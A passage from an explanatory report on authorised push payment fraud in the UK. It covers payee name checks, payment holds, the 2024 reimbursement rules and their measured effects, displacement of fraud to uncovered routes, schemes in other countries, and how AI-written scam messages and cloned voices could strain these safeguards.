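Before a payment leaves, many British banks compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account. This works equally well however convincing the caller sounds, but Ruth has to act on a mismatch while he is on the line to explain it away. The largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering about 90% of relevant transactions. UK consumers still lost £460 million in 2023 to frauds in which they authorised the payment themselves, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). ("APP" stands for authorised push payment.)

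Delaying a payment removes the caller's deadline. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Ruth could use that time to ring the number on her card or mention the transfer to a friend.

The drawback is that banks will also delay genuine payments. Frontier Economics estimates that after October 2024, these frauds accounted for about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. If a bank's software catches half of that fraud by value but also flags 1% of genuine payments, the bank delays about £172 of genuine payments for every £1 of fraud it catches. If it flags only 0.1% of genuine payments, the figure falls to about £17.

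A one-day delay is a minor nuisance for most payments, but it could be serious for someone buying a house. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments harder. It found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses, but did not quantify the cost.

Banks also ring customers about suspicious payments. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often had to talk to a customer directly to break the fraudster's "spell". But a second stranger who says he is from the fraud team may seem no more genuine to Ruth than the first. The bank could avoid this by holding the payment and asking her to ring the number on her card. Even then, she might hide the real reason for the transfer, as phantom hacker gangs tell their victims to.

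### Cancelling, recovering and reimbursing

A right to cancel gives much weaker protection than a delay before payment. Many countries let people withdraw from certain contracts, such as doorstep sales, within a few days, but consumers rarely use these rights. A delay applies automatically, whereas a victim has to realise that something is wrong before she cancels. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to evidence cited by Frontier Economics.

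By then, the money has usually moved on, and a fraudster won't honour a cancellation anyway. Under the UK's reimbursement rules, victims' banks have recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

Those rules took effect in October 2024. They require banks and other payment firms to repay most victims who authorise a payment to a fraudster's UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Ruth would probably get back at least £8,900 of her £9,000, because her bank may deduct up to £100. A firm can refuse a customer who was too careless, but the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims for this reason in the first 18 months.

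The PSR also reports that firms repaid 88% of the money lost in cases the rules covered, compared with an overall rate of 61% that the banking industry reported for 2024. Comparing these two figures overstates the improvement, because the 88% leaves out claims that fell outside the rules, which were nearly a third of claims in the later period. Frontier Economics compared all claims before and after the change and found that the repayment rate rose from 54% to 65%, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%.

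Romance-baiting victims are among the least likely to be covered, because the rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Both are common routes into a fake investment.

### Did reimbursement reduce fraud?

Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to two payment firms, but the gang may still keep the money. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that repaying victims is important but doesn't stop the fraud. Reimbursement could still reduce fraud indirectly, because firms that have to pay for fraud have more reason to prevent it.

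The two main sets of figures seem to conflict on whether fraud fell. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in authorised payment fraud in 2025, to £576.4 million, as Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026.

Frontier Economics and UK Finance disagree mostly because they date frauds differently. Frontier Economics used the date of the payment, while UK Finance used the date a firm closed the claim. If someone paid a fraudster in 2023 and her bank closed the claim in 2025, her case adds to the rise in UK Finance's figures even though the rules could not have protected her.

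Grouping frauds by the date of payment is better for judging the rules, but this method misses slow frauds. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so romance baiting could have grown without showing up in the total.

There was also no unaffected group of firms for comparison. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with liability making firms act, since receiving firms had rarely paid before. But unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and those firms had more room to improve. In October 2024, firms also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer, and more of them began checking payees' names.

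Interviews suggest that the rules had at least some effect. One firm told Frontier Economics that reimbursement was the main reason it had invested in payment holds, better monitoring and clearer warnings. Its losses were then about half of what it had forecast.

The number of fraudulent payments fell less sharply, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The PSR's announcement of the evaluation gives the fall as nearly 35,000, which seems to be the new monthly level rather than the decrease.

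### Displacement and cost

Some of the fraud probably moved to payments outside the rules. Losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rules, and Frontier Economics had already included many of those losses in its main total. The consumer group Which? (2026) also notes a sharp rise in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme doesn't cover.

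The overall benefit depends heavily on how much of this displacement the rules caused. Frontier Economics' estimates give the following balance if they caused the whole rise in international fraud:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud | +73 |
| Further fall, if frauds that victims report late followed the same pattern | +18 |
| Rise in international fraud | −39 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
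| Balance | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because fraud would otherwise have grown. The balance also leaves out victims' distress and the inconvenience of delayed payments. According to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator plans to consult formally on the rules in December 2026.

Banks can act only near the end of most campaigns. About 66% of authorised payment fraud cases start online and 17% start through phone networks, according to UK Finance data reported in Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). Online platforms and phone companies don't share the cost of reimbursement under the British rules, so they have less financial reason to stop the first message. UK Finance wants tougher duties for them, which would also ease the burden on its own members.

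Other countries spread responsibility more widely but give victims a weaker claim. Seers notes that only the UK requires reimbursement for this type of fraud. Since December 2024, banks and phone companies in Singapore have had to compensate some phishing victims if the firms failed in specified duties. The scheme excludes people who authorised the payment themselves, so Ruth would get nothing. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows the government to impose anti-scam duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation if a firm breaks those duties, but it may be hard to prove which firm was at fault when a campaign passes through several.

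### If the caller is an AI

Payment checks should work about equally well against human and AI operators. Both need an account to receive the money, and banks can examine that account however persuasive the conversation was. Calling back on a known number also works against both, as long as the gang doesn't control how the call is routed. Code words become more useful as voice cloning improves, because people can hardly tell a synthetic voice from a real one by listening.

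Training people to spot mistakes is likely to become less useful as models write better messages. Staff reports of suspicious emails may also lose some of their value. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. That is fast enough for a company to block most of a mass mailing, but if an AI writes a different email for each employee, it is harder to use one reported email to find the rest.

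More scam attempts could strain safeguards that need staff. If cheap AI callers doubled the number of people trying to make suspicious transfers, a bank would need about twice as many specialists to talk to them all. Automatically holding twice as many payments would cost the bank little extra, but it would delay more honest customers unless the software also became more accurate.
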